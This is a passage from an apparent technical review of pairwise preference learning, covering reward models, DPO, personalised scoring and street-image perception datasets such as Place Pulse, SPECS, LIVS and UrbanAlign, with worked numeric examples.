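The cautious score is the 1st percentile of a reply's predicted distribution, so it is low for replies that are good by one standard and terrible by the other. Using it roughly halved the number of harmful replies preferred, compared with a single score trained on both kinds of data, but lowered accuracy by two points.

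The distributions also showed that the input was missing information. In another version of the model, the reply's text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. However, a wide distribution doesn't identify who disagrees or why. The HH-RLHF dataset records which question each worker answered, so developers could train a separate model for each question and combine the scores openly.

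### Scores for groups and individuals

When researchers know who made each choice, the most direct remedy is to learn a separate score for each group. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that reward models trained for separate groups of workers matched each group's choices better than a shared model did. The work is preliminary and did not test whether the models produced better replies.

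*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the groups' preferences as separate goals and looks for results that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off. In the street example, this would rule out C, because everyone prefers B to C, but it would not choose between A and B.

Other methods learn a score for each person. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced one because averaging over different users can serve some subgroups badly. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes that people score replies on the same features but weight them differently. If one person values brevity and another values detail, a few comparisons from each can help estimate their weights without training a new model. *Uncertainty-Aware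 Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) also infers a person's preferences from one set of their choices, and uses a second set to train and test the personalised scores.

Predicting individual preferences is still hard. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), general reward models usually beat guessing but fell well short of the near-perfect accuracy that the benchmark allows. Larger models were not reliably more accurate. In one family, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 66% to 75% depending on the topic, while the 20-billion-parameter model scored 63% to 67%. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models on people's ratings of personalised replies, and the models' scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings. The trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another, and they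 were judging on behalf of the person each reply was written for, who would be a better judge.

Some methods need several people to judge the same pairs. In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) simulated crowds of 7 to 15 people comparing the movements of simulated robots. Their method weights each person's vote by how their choices relate to everyone else's. It usually beat a simple majority when some people made many more mistakes than others, and unusual weights helped reveal a minority with a different goal. The method assumes that most of the crowd shares one goal. It also requires a record of who made each choice, which Chhan and colleagues note is missing from public datasets such as HH-RLHF.

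SPECS identifies its participants, but its 5,000 comparisons per question are spread over 79,800 possible pairs. Two people therefore rarely judged the same pair, which makes it hard to tell a minority taste from a careless answer.

### Reporting disagreement and abstention

*Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (Mushkani, 2026) argues that a benchmark should publish people's disagreement alongside a model's score. Twelve people from seven community organisations in Montreal labelled 100 street scenes on 30 aspects, from visible features to overall impression. Seven vision-language models labelled the same scenes. The models' average agreement with the human consensus ranged from 0.16 to 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement, and was generally higher on aspects where people agreed more. A low score on a contested aspect may therefore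 reflect disagreement among people as well as a weak model.

For overall impression, several models answered "not applicable" more often than people did. This is partly because the models were told to use that answer when unsure, while people had a separate "cannot judge" option. Excluding these answers without reporting them would hide how often a model declined to judge, and counting them as ordinary labels could inflate the model's agreement with people.

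Mushkani recommends reporting agreement and abstention for each question and giving affected communities a say in the categories and scoring rules. His own consensus is fragile because only one to three people judged each scene. A survey based on pairwise comparisons could follow this advice by publishing its share of ties and showing some pairs to many people, so that readers can see how often respondents disagree.

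### When a pooled score is still useful

A pooled score has practical advantages. Shirali and colleagues point out that a chatbot needs one shared standard when it can't tell which type of user it is serving, and that such a standard may be preferable where truth or safety matters more than personal taste. They add that training and storing individual reward models is expensive. Similarly, a city has to choose one way to light or replant a street for everyone who uses it. Planners can use separate scores to see who would gain or lose, but someone must still decide how much weight to give each group.

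When a group has little data, a pooled score can estimate the group's view better than the group's own score does. For an image that wins about half its comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is 25 percentage points with four comparisons from the group, but 10 points with 25 comparisons from everyone. The group's own figure will usually be more accurate only if the group's real win rate differs from the pooled one by more than about 23 points.

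Researchers can also combine the two figures by pulling each group's estimate towards the pooled one, and pulling harder when the group has less data. Statisticians call this shrinkage. *PEBS* (2026) applies it to individual annotators, who use a 0 to 100 rating scale in different ways. Suppose the street image's real win rate within a group typically differs from its pooled rate by 10 points. If the pooled rate is 50% and a group chose the image in three of its four comparisons, the combined estimate is about 53%. With the same rate over 25 comparisons, it would be about 63%.

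## LIVS and UrbanAlign: language-model methods applied to street images

Local Intersectional Visual Spaces (LIVS) is a dataset of choices by people in Montreal between computer-generated pictures of public spaces. Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used it to fine-tune an image generator with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that other researchers had developed for language models. UrbanAlign, a 2026 project, uses Place Pulse 2.0 votes to correct a vision-language model's judgements of streets without changing the model.

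### Six criteria from community workshops

Researchers chose the questions in Place Pulse and SPECS. Mushkani and colleagues wanted the people who use public spaces to choose the criteria, so they spent two years working with 30 community organisations. In six workshops, 28 participants looked at 16 images of existing public spaces, two at a time, and described their reactions. This produced 634 concepts, such as lighting, seating and signs in several languages. Merging similar concepts left 35, which participants ranked and refined in another workshop and 34 interviews. The final six criteria were accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

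Participants also wrote 440 prompts with help from computer scientists and architects, and GPT-4o wrote about 2,910 more. Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, produced up to 20 images for each prompt. A program kept the four most different images so that people would not have to choose between near-copies.

Eighteen people then compared the images in pairs. They judged each pair on three of the six criteria, picked at random, because people in a pilot had found it difficult to judge all six at once. For each criterion, the eighteen participants moved a slider towards the image they preferred or left it in the middle if they had no preference.

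LIVS contains 37,710 comparisons of 13,462 images. Of the comparisons, 35,510 were for training and 2,200 tested the fine-tuned generator. Mushkani and colleagues multiply the total by three to get about 113,130 judgements on single criteria, but this is an upper limit because people had to answer for only one criterion per pair. The training data contain nearly 2,000 comparisons per person, whereas each of the 1,000 people in SPECS made 50. LIVS therefore records a few people's views in detail and can't show how common those views are in Montreal.

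### How direct preference optimisation works

DPO combines the two stages of standard RLHF, training a reward model and then training a second model to score highly on it. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, started from the goal of the second stage. Write s(x, y) for the score of output y on prompt x, π for the model in training and π_ref for a frozen copy of the original. For each prompt, RLHF looks for the π that maximises

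average score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original. The best possible model has a known formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(s(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

It makes each output more or less likely according to its score. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × e^(s(x, y)/β) over every possible output, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score as a log ratio:

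s(x, y) = β × ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × ln Z(x).

Substituting this expression for the score turns the goal into β × ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*, so π* is the best model.

The difficulty is Z(x). An image generator can produce an astronomical number of images, so nobody can add them all up. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. If someone chose image c over image r for the same prompt, both scores contain the same β × ln Z(x), which cancels:

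P(c over r) = σ(β × ln(π*(c | x) / π_ref(c | x)) − β × ln(π*(r | x) / π_ref(r | x))).

The table shows this for an imaginary generator that can produce only three images, with β set to 1.

| Image | Original probability | Score | Original probability × e^score | New probability | ln(new / original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
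| C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |

Here Z is 2.793, and its logarithm is 1.027. Each log ratio is 1.027 below the image's score, so the gaps between images are the same in both columns. Either column gives a 73% chance that people choose A over B.

DPO replaces π* with the model being trained and minimises the usual loss, −ln P(c over r), so the model acts as its own scoring function. The cancellation works only when both images come from the same prompt. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two images' scores, training can reduce it by making both images less likely, as long as the rejected one becomes less likely faster.

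### Adapting the method to image generators

A language model gives a probability for every word, so multiplying these gives the probability of a whole reply. No such calculation works for a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion XL, because many different sequences of noise-removing steps can lead to the same image, and nobody can add up the probabilities of all of them. Wallace and colleagues' 2023 version of DPO for diffusion models replaces the log ratio with a comparison of prediction errors:

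1. Add the same level of random noise to the chosen and rejected images.
2. Have the model in training and the frozen copy each predict the noise in both images.
3. For each image, subtract the trained model's squared error from the frozen copy's. The result, the gain, is positive if training has made the model better at recovering that image.
4. Minimise −ln σ(k × (gain on the chosen image − gain on the rejected image)), where k is a constant.

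Squared errors can replace log probabilities because a diffusion model treats each step as a draw from a bell curve, and the logarithm of the curve's height falls in proportion to the squared distance from its centre. The method is still an approximation because it adds noise to a finished image instead of following the steps the model would have taken to produce it.

For example, suppose the gain is 0.02 on the chosen image and −0.01 on the rejected one, and k is 50. The model gives the observed choice a probability of σ(1.5), or 82%. This method needs only the pairs and people's choices, whereas ReFL, the earlier method for training generators, needed ImageReward to score each picture.

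### Results for the fine-tuned generator

DPO needs one winner per pair, but LIVS has up to three answers per pair, each for a different criterion. Mushkani and colleagues took a majority vote, so an image that won on comfort and invitingness but lost on accessibility counted as the winner. The label can also depend on which criteria were included. If someone would prefer the left image on four criteria and the right image on two, the right image would win under 4 of the 20 possible sets of three criteria.

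In the 2,200 test comparisons, people preferred the fine-tuned generator's image in about 700 and the original's in about 300, and were neutral in about 1,100. (These rounded figures leave about 100 comparisons unaccounted for.) The fine-tuned generator won about 70% of the comparisons in which people had a preference, but only about 60% if each neutral answer counts as half a win for each generator.

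Improvements were clearer for comfort and invitingness, which had more training judgements than the other criteria. People gave more neutral answers for inclusivity and diversity. Mushkani and colleagues suggest that more data could help, but each criterion had the same chance of appearing, so the uneven numbers partly reflect how easily people could judge each one from a picture. Comfort may have improved more because a bench is easy to see. Collecting more answers about inclusivity would not make it easier to see in a picture.

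The fine-tuned generator produced clearer walkways and more seating, but did not reliably add ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages. Images generated from human-written prompts received fewer neutral answers than those from GPT-4o's prompts, probably because the human prompts were more specific. Training ignored neutral answers, although they could have taught the generator which differences don't matter to people.

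Most participants preferred the fine-tuned generator at least slightly, but two who had joined after the main workshops showed no clear preference. The improvement may be smaller for people who didn't help define the criteria, though two people are too few to prove this. Participants with mobility difficulties typically gave lower scores for accessibility or safety, a difference that a majority vote across criteria can hide.

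### How UrbanAlign corrects a model's judgements

Zhang and colleagues started from the idea that a vision-language model may notice the right things in a street but combine them badly. Their method, UrbanAlign, has three stages, which they run separately for each Place Pulse question:

1. **Finding qualities to score.** TrueSkill turns the human votes into a score for each image. GPT-4o looks at five high-scoring and five low-scoring images and lists 5 to 10 visible qualities that might explain the difference. For wealth, these included the state of façades, pavements and plants.
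2. **Scoring the qualities.** For each pair of images, GPT-4o first describes what is visible, then argues for each image in turn, and finally scores both images from 1 to 10 on every quality.
3. **Calibrating the result.** The method finds 10 to 50 similar pairs that people have already judged. A regression on those pairs learns how differences in the qualities relate to differences in TrueSkill scores, then predicts the result for the new pair.

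Write yᵢ for the TrueSkill difference in reference pair i and Δᵢ for its list of quality differences. The regression chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ aᵢ × (yᵢ − w · Δᵢ)² + λ × |w|²,

where aᵢ is larger for more similar pairs and λ discourages extreme weights. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for modern buildings and 0.4 for cleanliness. If the left street scores 3 points higher on modern buildings and 1 point lower on cleanliness, its predicted lead is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 TrueSkill points. A lead close to zero counts as a tie.

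The weights differ from pair to pair because a quality may matter more in some places than in others. In a suburb, for instance, well-kept plants may be the best sign of wealth. A single regression for all pairs, using the same quality scores, reached 61.2% accuracy, compared with 72.2% for UrbanAlign.

### What the 72.2% accuracy means

In the latest version of the paper, UrbanAlign scores 11.0 points higher than the best baseline trained on human votes and 15.5 points higher than asking GPT-4o which street it would pick. An earlier version reported a 15.1-point lead over the best trained baseline. The table shows accuracy in per cent by question, along with the 2016 results of Dubey and colleagues' ranking network.

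| Question | GPT-4o before calibration | UrbanAlign | UrbanAlign's test pairs | Ranking network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 68.4 | 81.6 | 49 | 73.5 |
| Beautiful | 63.9 | 69.8 | 43 | 70.2 |
| Lively | 58.5 | 69.4 | 49 | 70.3 |
| Wealthy | 62.9 | 74.0 | 50 | 65.7 |
| Boring | 38.9 | 70.2 | 47 | 66.1 |
| Depressing | 42.9 | 68.2 | 44 | 62.8 |
| Average | 55.9 | 72.2 | – | 68.1 |

The last column comes from a harder test. Dubey and colleagues tested their network on ordinary votes, most of them the only vote on a pair, whereas Zhang and colleagues used only pairs with at least two votes and a clear majority. Suppose each voter has a 75% chance of choosing the street that most people would choose. A model that always chose that street would match 75% of single votes, but 90% of the choices on which two voters agreed (0.5625 / (0.5625 + 0.0625)).

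The number of test pairs is also very small. The paper says that 83 to 260 pairs per question were available for testing, but its table of confidence intervals lists 43 to 50. All six accuracies are consistent with the smaller counts. For safety, 40 correct answers out of 49 gives the reported 81.6%, but no whole number of correct answers out of 260 does. The 95% interval for safety runs from 69% to 92%, which includes the ranking network's 73.5%.

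One likely reason for the smaller numbers is a filter that drops pairs on which the method is less confident. For every question, the best settings kept 60% of pairs. In the earlier version, the baselines' accuracies for wealth are consistent with a test of 83 pairs, so they probably include the uncertain pairs that UrbanAlign skipped.

UrbanAlign's reported accuracy is also in doubt because of how its settings were chosen. It was 58.4% accurate with default settings and 72.2% accurate after a search through 50,000 combinations. With at most 50 pairs per question, accuracy has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so picking the best of many settings on the test pairs can produce a large gain by luck. The latest version of the paper describes a separate set of pairs for choosing settings, but its six accuracies are identical to those in the earlier version, which used fewer pairs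 and had no such set.

Much of the improvement from calibration on boring and depressing streets may come from correcting a reversed scale rather than from learning how people weigh the qualities of a street. The uncalibrated model did worse than guessing on those questions. The greener street was the more depressing one in only 33% of pairs, so always choosing the less green street could have been right up to 67% of the time, nearly as often as UrbanAlign.

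UrbanAlign isn't tied to one model, since an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL, gave an average of 72.5%. It is also cheap, at about 1.4 cents per pair, compared with an estimated 14 cents for a human comparison. (Zhang and colleagues report a saving of 98.6%, but they compare the cost of 164,000 machine-judged pairs with that of 1.17 million human votes. The saving per comparison is about 90%.)

### Can vision-language models replace human raters?

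Models recognise what is in a street more reliably than they judge what people think of it. *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025) found that most of the seven models tested on the Montreal benchmark, described in the section on SPECS, did better on objective aspects than on subjective ones. When several labels could apply, the score was the number of labels used by both the model and the human consensus, divided by the number used by either. For example, if people chose "trees" and "grass" and the model chose "trees" and "flowers", the score was one third.

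The models did best on aspects such as vegetation, the presence of people and the layout of the space, where scores averaged 0.39 to 0.47 across the models. Scores were near zero for sustainability, public amenities and cultural elements, and next lowest for safety measures and accessibility features. Some of these features were rare in the images, and the human consensus was uncertain. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. But the weak aspects overlap with what the Montreal residents in LIVS cared about most.

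A replacement for human raters should also give similar scores to two photographs of the same unchanged street. *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash and repeated Google Street View photographs from five American cities. At 435 places with no recorded redevelopment, scores on a 10-point scale changed by an average of 0.80 points from one photograph to the next, compared with 1.19 points between two different streets in the same city. For liveliness, scores differed more between two photographs of the same street than between two different streets.

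The 1.19-point difference is between street averages, and averaging over all of a street's photographs removes some noise. Single photographs of different streets differed by 1.57 points, about twice as much as single photographs of the same street.

About half of the variance in scores came from the scoring process rather than the photograph. Saving the same image with slightly different compression, which people can't see, changed scores by 0.52 points, and asking the questions in a different order changed them by 0.53. Averaging over several orders removes some of this noise. The rest of the variance came from differences between the photographs, and simple measures of brightness, contrast and sharpness couldn't predict it.

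This makes maps of change at single points unreliable. Redevelopment typically moved scores by only 0.2 to 0.35 points on the qualities that responded to it. Of the 10% of places that changed most on those qualities, only one in five had been redeveloped, compared with one in twelve overall. The results were clearer across large groups of places, where redeveloped streets looked wealthier, better maintained and less green. The study had no human ratings of the same repeated photographs, so it can't show whether people would be more consistent. A voter also sees only one photograph, in whatever weather it was taken.

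A language model's judgments may also reflect some regions' perspectives more than others. In *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash describe and score 3,000 street scenes from around the world. Each model answered once with no assigned cultural perspective and once from the perspective of each of seven world regions. The neutral descriptions were about 23% closer in meaning to those from the European and North American perspective than to the average of the other six. Scores followed the same pattern, and those for wealth and safety changed most with the perspective.

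The models' default answers resemble their simulated answers for Europeans or North Americans. This doesn't prove that the defaults match how people from those places judge streets, but it is a good reason not to treat a model's default score as neutral.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the models could reproduce differences in SPECS between groups defined by gender, age, or country. In 81.7% of cases, a model made the same choice for every group. Since SPECS has only a few comparisons per image for many groups, some of the differences the models missed may have been noise in the human data. Even so, a planner can't use a model that makes the same choice for women and men to find out that they disagree about a street.

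For now, the best-supported uses are recording visible features and comparing large groups of streets, with a sample of human choices as a check. Human raters are still needed for decisions about a single street and for finding out who disagrees.

### Judging designs before anyone builds them

A model can predict people's appraisals without representing a scene as they do. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the models' beauty scores had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.64 with those of a classifier trained on Place Pulse votes. Their descriptions were much less like people's. For 1,000 photographs from Geograph, a volunteer archive covering Britain and Ireland, the human descriptions varied far more in content and wording. They were also less positive, averaging 0.39 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.82 to 0.98 for the models. Asking the models to answer from a British perspective brought their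 descriptions only slightly closer to the human ones. (Part of the difference in variety is unsurprising, because many people wrote the human descriptions and each model wrote all of its own.)

In UrbanAlign, streets with better infrastructure looked wealthier in 67% of the test pairs, and streets with better façades did in 71%. Yet the average weights for these qualities were negative, at −1.86 and −0.92, while modern buildings had a weight of 2.31. This can happen in a regression when qualities tend to occur together. If modern buildings usually come with good infrastructure, a large positive weight on modern buildings and a negative weight on infrastructure can still predict people's choices well.

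Designers often break such patterns. They can, for example, repair the pavement and leave the buildings alone. With a negative weight on infrastructure, the method would then predict that the repaired street looks poorer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that planners use the weights to decide what to improve, but good predictions for existing streets don't show what changing one feature would do.

The risk grows when designers use a score to choose among many proposals, or train a generator to maximise it. As with chatbots and image generators, both methods will favour designs that the scoring model overrates. Dubey and colleagues' network, for instance, rated wooded highways as very safe. A designer who followed its scores might keep adding trees, even where they block the view of the path ahead.

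Pictures of proposals also differ from photographs of real streets. In the study of repeated photographs, models tended to score degraded images as worse-looking streets, so a crisp, sunny rendering could beat a grey photograph of the existing street on image quality alone. When the researchers rendered 40 panoramas through two different virtual cameras, the model reported physical changes in 23, although both views showed the same scene at the same moment. Using the same virtual camera for both views reduced this to 2. Planners who compare a proposal with an existing street should therefore show both with the same style, viewpoint and lighting.

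A scoring model also needs testing on pairs of pictures that differ in one design feature, with residents choosing between them. If residents prefer the version with a ramp and the model doesn't give it a higher score, the model is unsuitable for judging accessibility, however well it predicts votes on existing streets. Residents can judge only what a picture shows, so someone still has to check the plans to make sure the ramp isn't too steep.

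## What the datasets share, and when one score fits them

The first table compares what people judged in the main datasets, and the second compares what researchers did with the choices. Both leave out UrbanAlign, which reuses the Place Pulse 2.0 votes.

| Dataset | Context | Items | Who chose | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place Pulse 1.0 | The question alone | Photographs of four cities | Website visitors | Which place looks safer, more upper-class or more unique? |
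| Place Pulse 2.0 | The question alone | Photographs of 56 cities | Website visitors | Six questions, such as which place looks livelier |
| SPECS | The question alone | Photographs of five cities | 1,000 recruited residents | The same six questions and four more |
| HH-RLHF | The conversation so far | Chatbot replies | Crowdworkers | Which reply is more helpful and honest, or more harmful? |
| SHP | A Reddit post | Comments | Reddit users | None, since users voted on single comments |
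| Pick-a-Pic | A prompt | Generated images | The people who wrote the prompts | Which image is better? |
| ImageReward | A prompt | Generated images | Trained annotators | How do these images rank? |
| LIVS | A prompt | Generated images of public spaces | 18 people in Montreal | Which image is better on three of six criteria? |

| Dataset | Treatment of ties | Comparisons per item | Main use of the scores |
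|---|---|---|---|
| Place Pulse 1.0 | Lower both images' win rates | 23 to 45 per question | Measuring how unequal cities look |
| Place Pulse 2.0 | Left out | About 3.5 per question | Scoring streets that nobody has compared |
| SPECS | Lower both images' win rates | About 25 per question | Comparing groups of people |
| HH-RLHF | Left out | 1 | Training chatbots |
| SHP | Left out | Up to 49 | Training reward models |
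| Pick-a-Pic | Half a choice for each image | 1 or more | Picking the best generated images |
| ImageReward | Left out | Up to 8, all from one ranking | Training an image generator |
| LIVS | Left out | About 5.6 | Training an image generator directly on the choices |

Only Place Pulse 1.0 and SPECS have both a shared question and enough comparisons per image for useful per-item scores.

### Scores on different prompts

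Because people normally compare replies only within a prompt, their choices leave the scores of replies to different prompts unconnected. To see this in the loss, write s(x, y) for the score of item y in context x, and add an amount a(x) that depends only on the context. If someone chose item c over item r, the loss becomes

−log σ([s(x, c) + a(x)] − [s(x, r) + a(x)]) = −log σ(s(x, c) − s(x, r)).

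The added amount cancels, even if it differs for every prompt. For example, suppose a reward model scores two replies to a cooking prompt at 3 and 1, and two replies to a physics prompt at 2 and 1. If people chose the higher-scored reply each time, the losses are 0.127 and 0.313. Adding 5 to both physics scores leaves the losses unchanged but moves the better physics reply from 1 point below the better cooking reply to 4 points above it.

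With street photographs, the question takes the place of the prompt. All the photographs share one question, so a single constant applies to all of them and the choices can determine the gap between any two streets. Each question has its own zero point, so a street that scores 2 for safety and 1 for beauty isn't necessarily more safe than beautiful.

A trained reward model ends up with some value of a(x) for each prompt, but no human comparison tests that value. It depends on the network's starting weights and on how the network generalises between similar texts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly calls a reward model a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device".

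The offsets are harmless when a system picks the best of several replies to one prompt, or when developers compare two chatbots' average scores on the same prompts. They also don't affect the ideal result of RLHF, because a(x) changes the average score on a prompt by the same amount whatever the chatbot writes. In practice, large offsets can make training noisier, but developers can remove them by subtracting the average score of several replies to the same prompt.

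Offsets matter when a system applies one cut-off to every prompt, such as blocking any reply that scores below zero. They also matter when developers pick the highest-scoring examples from a dataset with many prompts, or compare chatbots that answered different questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises adding a calibration step before using reward scores for safety checks or to decide which model should handle a request.

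### Comparing replies to different prompts

Another solution is to compare replies across prompts. If someone judges a cooking reply against a physics reply, the two prompts' offsets no longer cancel, so the choice gives evidence about the difference between those offsets. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argued for such comparisons for a different reason: they should produce more accurate labels.

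Two replies by the same chatbot to the same prompt are often close in quality, and people make more mistakes on close pairs. Suppose the gaps in quality follow a bell curve centred on zero and people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. People then choose the better reply about 67% of the time if the gaps have a standard deviation of 1, and about 78% of the time if it is 2. Replies to different prompts differ more in quality on average, because some prompts get better replies than others. Sun and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of distributions, labels from comparing replies to different prompts are at least as accurate as labels from comparing replies to the same prompt.

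They then tested the idea on prompts from HH-RLHF, using published reward models in place of human annotators. For each setting, they trained a scoring function on up to 40,000 labels, used it to pick the best of 500 replies to a new prompt, and had the simulated annotator score that reply. Cross-prompt comparisons gave better results than same-prompt ones across six language models.

Cross-prompt comparisons helped most when the two replies to each prompt were close in quality. The researchers created such pairs by taking the two middle-ranked replies out of ten. Same-prompt labels on these pairs often failed to produce a useful scoring function. When the researchers used the best and worst replies instead, cross-prompt comparisons helped much less. Randomly chosen replies resembled the close pairs, so the problem is probably common in practice.

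Simulated annotators, not people, made all of these comparisons. The proof assumes that annotators can judge a given quality gap equally well whether two replies answer the same prompt or different ones, which is doubtful when one reply explains a recipe and the other explains gravity. A simulated annotator can compare any two replies because it gives each one a number. But if it was trained only on same-prompt choices, no human judgement supports how it scores replies to one prompt relative to replies to another. People could instead judge how well each reply answers its own prompt, which is closer to giving a rating.

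### When the Bradley-Terry model holds

Within a single context, scores are meaningful only if they can reproduce people's choices. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) worked out what fitting scores recovers from the data alone, without assuming that true scores exist.

Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a record has context x, winner y and loser y′. The Bradley-Terry model fits exactly when there is a positive number h(x, y) for each item such that

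P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every pair that people compare. The left side is the odds that y wins, and the score is the logarithm of h.

One way to satisfy this condition is to draw the winner and the loser independently. If p₊ is the distribution of winners in a context and p₋ is the distribution of losers, the odds that y beats y′ are p₊(y) × p₋(y′) divided by p₊(y′) × p₋(y). The score of y is therefore ln(p₊(y) / p₋(y)). The table gives an example with three items.

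| Item | Share of winners | Share of losers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 0.92 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| C | 20% | 50% | −0.92 |

A beats C in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of draws and loses to it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so A wins 25/29 = 86% of their comparisons. The scores give the same answer, since σ(1.83) = 0.86.

Developers can arrange this independence by having a strong model write the winners and a weak model write the losers. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. People's choices can follow the Bradley-Terry model even if winners and losers are related, as long as some independent process would give the same choice probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues treat strong dependence as a warning sign, for example when someone produces the winner by editing the loser. Winners and losers in SHP are also dependent, because each winner appeared after its loser. Independence is hard to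 test in data as complex as text.

### What the fit gives when the model fails

Training produces scores whether or not the model holds. Pukdee and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest on average to people's real choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The distance for each pair is the KL divergence, which has the same formula as PickScore's loss, with the real probabilities as the targets.

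Suppose people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. If each pair is equally common, every item wins half its comparisons and all three get the same score. If A and B meet twice as often as the other pairs, the best-fit scores are 0.16 for A, 0 for C and −0.16 for B.

| Choice | Share of people who make it | Prediction with equal frequencies | Prediction when A meets B twice as often |
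|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 50% | 58% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% | 46% |
| C over A | 70% | 50% | 46% |

The ranking in the last column depends entirely on which pairs the survey used. More votes won't improve the predictions, because no set of scores can match the voters' choices. Pukdee and colleagues found the same limit in a simulation. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the choices followed the Bradley-Terry model and 6.6 points when they did not. The scores were close to their best possible values in both cases.

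Fitted scores can also rank items wrongly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which A is the best item, B is second and C is last. Most people choose correctly in every pair, but B's advantage over C is obvious and A's advantages are hard to notice. In one version, people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. B comes first because it wins the most comparisons overall, as the Borda result implies.

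Exact scores exist only if the logarithms of the odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. In this example the log odds are 0.4 for A over B, 2 for B over C and −0.4 for C over A, which add up to 2.

Xing attributes this to people's limited attention. A split vote can mean that two replies are equally good, or that one contains a serious error that few people noticed. The Bradley-Terry model gives the two replies similar scores in both cases. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, who did little fact-checking, would have produced votes of both kinds. Xing also proved that choices alone can't separate an item's real value from how easy that value is to see. If attention is weak, halving it quadruples the number of votes needed to tell which of two items is better.

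Xing analysed human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare replies from two chatbots, and found a circular component larger than sampling noise would produce. Uneven attention could cause this, but so could disagreement between voters or differences between their prompts.

### Models that allow circular preferences

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replaced the single score with a list of numbers. In the simplest version of their General Preference Model, each reply has two numbers. If reply A has (a₁, a₂) and reply B has (b₁, b₂), the log odds that people choose A are

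a₁ × b₂ − a₂ × b₁.

Swapping the replies changes only the sign, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. Setting the second number to 1 for every reply gives a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

The two numbers can also represent a circle of preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Let A be (0.99, 0), B be (−0.49, 0.86) and C be (−0.49, −0.86), three evenly spaced points around a centre. The log odds are then about 0.85 for each of these wins, which reproduces the 70% shares in the example above. Longer lists of numbers can represent any pattern of pairwise probabilities.

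A model that reads two replies together, like Place Pulse 2.0's pair classifier, can represent circular preferences too, but comparing K replies takes about K² readings. The General Preference Model reads each reply once. It had near-perfect accuracy on a set of circular preferences that the researchers built, where a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing. It also beat the Bradley-Terry model on the RewardBench benchmark. The first result shows that the model can learn circular preferences, but it is little evidence of how common they are in people's judgements.

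If preferences are circular, there may be no best reply to train towards. Some researchers treat training as a game in which a chatbot tries to write replies people would choose over any competitor's. In the three-reply example, the best strategy is to give each reply a third of the time. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains chatbots with the General Preference Model and calculates a separate training signal for each of the model's dimensions. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes splitting preferences into a part that scores can express and a circular part.

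The extra flexibility is a disadvantage when data are sparse. Fang and colleagues' general count implies that scoring 100 photographs requires estimating 99 free scores, while modeling each pair separately requires estimating 4,950 probabilities. This may be one reason Place Pulse 2.0's ranking network beat its pair classifier, although only the classifier could represent circular preferences.

### Margin and connectivity

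Even when exact scores exist, a limited number of comparisons may not reveal them. Pukdee and colleagues identified two properties that affect how well a model learns a scoring function. One is the margin, the true gap between two items' scores. The model orders a pair correctly if its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the margin, so pairs with large margins are easier.

Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons pin down the scores that matter in later use. To calculate it, take two possible scoring functions, f and g, and find

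(average squared difference between their gaps on the training pairs) / (variance of f − g on the test items),

with the variance taken within each context. The connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all possible f and g. A low value means that two scoring functions could agree on nearly every training pair and still disagree about the test items.

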